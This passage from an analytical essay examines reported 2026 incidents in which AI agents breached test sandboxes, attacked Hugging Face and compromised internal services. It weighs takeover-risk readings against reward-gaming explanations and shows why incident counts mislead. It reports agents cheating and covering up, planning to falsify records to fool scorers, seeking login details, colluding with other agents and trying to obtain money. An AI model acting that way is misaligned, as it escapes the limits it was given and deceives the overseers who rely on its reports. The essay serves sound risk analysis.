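Capability contributed less here than in the Hugging Face breach. The models used basic techniques against weak defences, and they didn't have to break out to reach the internet because they already had unintended access. Anthropic had also turned off its usual filters and monitoring, which it says would have blocked the behaviour.

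The newest model behaved best, which counts against the idea that models simply become more prone to harmful behavior as they become more capable. But Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models faced different situations, and one run each from Mythos 5 and the research model is weak evidence of how either usually behaves.

Mythos 5 also tried and failed to obtain money for one step of its plan. This is a small real-world example of what instrumental convergence predicts, but it doesn't suggest that the model was seeking money for anything beyond the task.

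Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That description fits the third case well but the first less well, because in the first, Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that the system was real. In two of those runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which makes it unclear whether its behaviour was a mistake or misalignment.

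### Four readings of the Hugging Face attack

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, sees the attack as a step towards something much worse. In lectures published in November 2026, he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the published version, says Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

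Christiano puts the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower because developers won't do that, but he thinks it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He says no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any particular number. His estimate is therefore a personal judgement, and the attack can't confirm it.

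In *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Rai reports that Amodei extrapolated from the same event. Amodei warned in September that a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This prediction assumes that capability rises while the propensity to attack stays roughly the same. If better training makes the next models less likely to attack, the prediction becomes much less plausible.

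In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the problem is companies training models to score well on narrow measures, such as how many tasks they complete, and not that models are too advanced. He says this training encourages models to cheat. He compares them to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, whereas many people see the attack as a powerful model trying to take control from humans. He recommends simpler measures and models that specialise in one kind of work.

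Under Acemoglu's explanation, risk still depends partly on capability. Agents with the same bad training do more damage if they are better at hacking. He also suspects that models become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. If so, risk would rise with capability as long as companies kept training models in the same way.

Two authors in the Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that training had rewarded cheating and cover-ups, and that the agents reused these tactics when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. They still take the danger seriously, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. They are more worried about how people will use these tools.

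They also point out that every high-profile incident involved models in tests designed to push their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. OpenAI reports an incident that complicates the first claim. On 8 May, well before the attack, an agent tried to compromise an internal service while training on an ordinary spreadsheet task. This too happened inside the company, so it doesn't contradict the claim about released products.

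### What would separate the readings

Whether the agents had volition depends partly on what the word means, and the answer may not help predict what similar agents will do next. The disagreement between Christiano and Acemoglu about how to fix the problem is more useful. Both blame training that rewards high scores. Acemoglu thinks better measures and more specialised models would largely fix the problem, while Christiano thinks no available fix is reliable yet, because models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

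Developers could test this by training two equally capable models, one with the flawed rewards and one without, and putting both in a sealed copy of the network. They could then repeat the comparison with more capable models. If the corrected models stopped attacking at every capability level, and auditors found no sign of better concealment, that would support Acemoglu's view. If the attacks returned or became harder to detect as capability rose, that would support Christiano's.

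A further test would examine how far the agents would go. In a sealed simulation, researchers could make a human supervisor the only obstacle to a high score and see whether the agents tried to deceive or disable that person. The existing records contain some hints:

- **Evidence of narrow aims.** When agents considered falsifying their own records, they planned to fool the automated scorer, not people. One leading agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack produced nothing useful about the test.
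- **Evidence of wider aims.** METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

The second group of findings fits Christiano's worry better, because seeking general access and helping other agents go beyond trying to raise one's own score. However, the models may have helped other agents because OpenAI had trained them to work together, which would be less alarming. METR did not have time to check the 100 classifications in detail.

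The claim in the Breakthrough Journal needs evidence from ordinary use. Companies could search the records of released products for similar behaviour and publish how many tasks they searched. Finding serious cases with all safeguards on would refute the claim, while finding none over a long period of use would strengthen it.

The key test of Amodei's forecast is whether harmful tendencies persist as models become more capable. The evidence so far is mixed. Newer Claude models left their test sandbox much less often than older ones, but GPT-6 Astra completed more forbidden attacks in simulation than its predecessor.

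The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether agents would have gone further and which training runs caused the behaviour. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question. OpenAI has examined the training, but it has locked away the main model, so outside researchers can't simply run it again.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a reason to take precautions before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't show which reading of the attack is right, since people who accept Acemoglu's explanation could also support stronger containment.

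### Why incident counts can't settle the question

It might seem easier to count incidents each year and see whether the number rises as models improve. But the number of reported incidents depends on three things:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{tasks} \times \text{incidents per task} \times \text{share reported}$$

Only the middle term measures how often AI systems cause incidents. In this invented example, that rate falls by 60% while the number of reported incidents triples.

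| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 500 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 1 | 0.4 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 20% | 30% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 60 |

A headline saying that incidents had tripled would be an exaggeration, because the true number only doubled. A company that announced a 60% fall in the rate would also mislead, since twice as many people may have been harmed. If the share of incidents reported had instead dropped to 10%, the reported number would have stayed at 20 and shown no increase.

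The share of incidents that is reported can change quickly. Anthropic's three breaches became public because the company searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. Without that search, the official record would probably still contain no such breaches between April and July.

Disclosure of misuse has also changed. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists one group under Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage campaign and 37 under the company's September 2026 report on misuse. The first report was about a single campaign and the second covered many, so the difference doesn't mean that misuse rose 37-fold.

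Near misses are even less likely to appear in the count. When the agents took over an internal service in early July, OpenAI's staff treated it as a security problem and resumed testing. The details became public only in the investigation of the much larger attack that followed. Other companies may have had similar episodes that caused no outside harm, so nobody had a reason to report them.

Entry dates in AI incident databases can also distort a trend. OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September, although the breaches happened between April and July and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. A chart based on entry dates would show a rise in the wrong month.

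There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. Anthropic's breaches could count as three incidents, as six test runs, or as more than 15 affected systems. The Harvard Gazette's figure of hundreds of breached systems in 2026 uses yet another unit, so it can't be added to the others.

Even the denominators that companies publish aren't comparable. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. METR says that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The share that joined the attack would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and just under 1% if there were 80,000. Comparing these rates would make OpenAI's models look roughly 200 to 800 times as dangerous as Anthropic's.

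That conclusion would be wrong for at least two reasons. OpenAI's agents had different tasks, many of them impossible, and they could recruit one another. Among 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One agent's discovery could therefore lead hundreds of agents to join, so the share that joined isn't a stable measure of how each agent would behave alone.

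Anthropic's review could be more useful if the company repeated it with the same definitions and a similar set of tests. If the underlying rate were still six breaches per review and the runs were independent, a later review of 141,006 runs would find no breaches by chance only about 0.25% of the time. But four of the six runs came from the same scenario, so it is more cautious to count three separate incidents, which raises the chance to about 5%. The count could also fall to zero without any change in the models if Anthropic had disconnected the tests from the internet.
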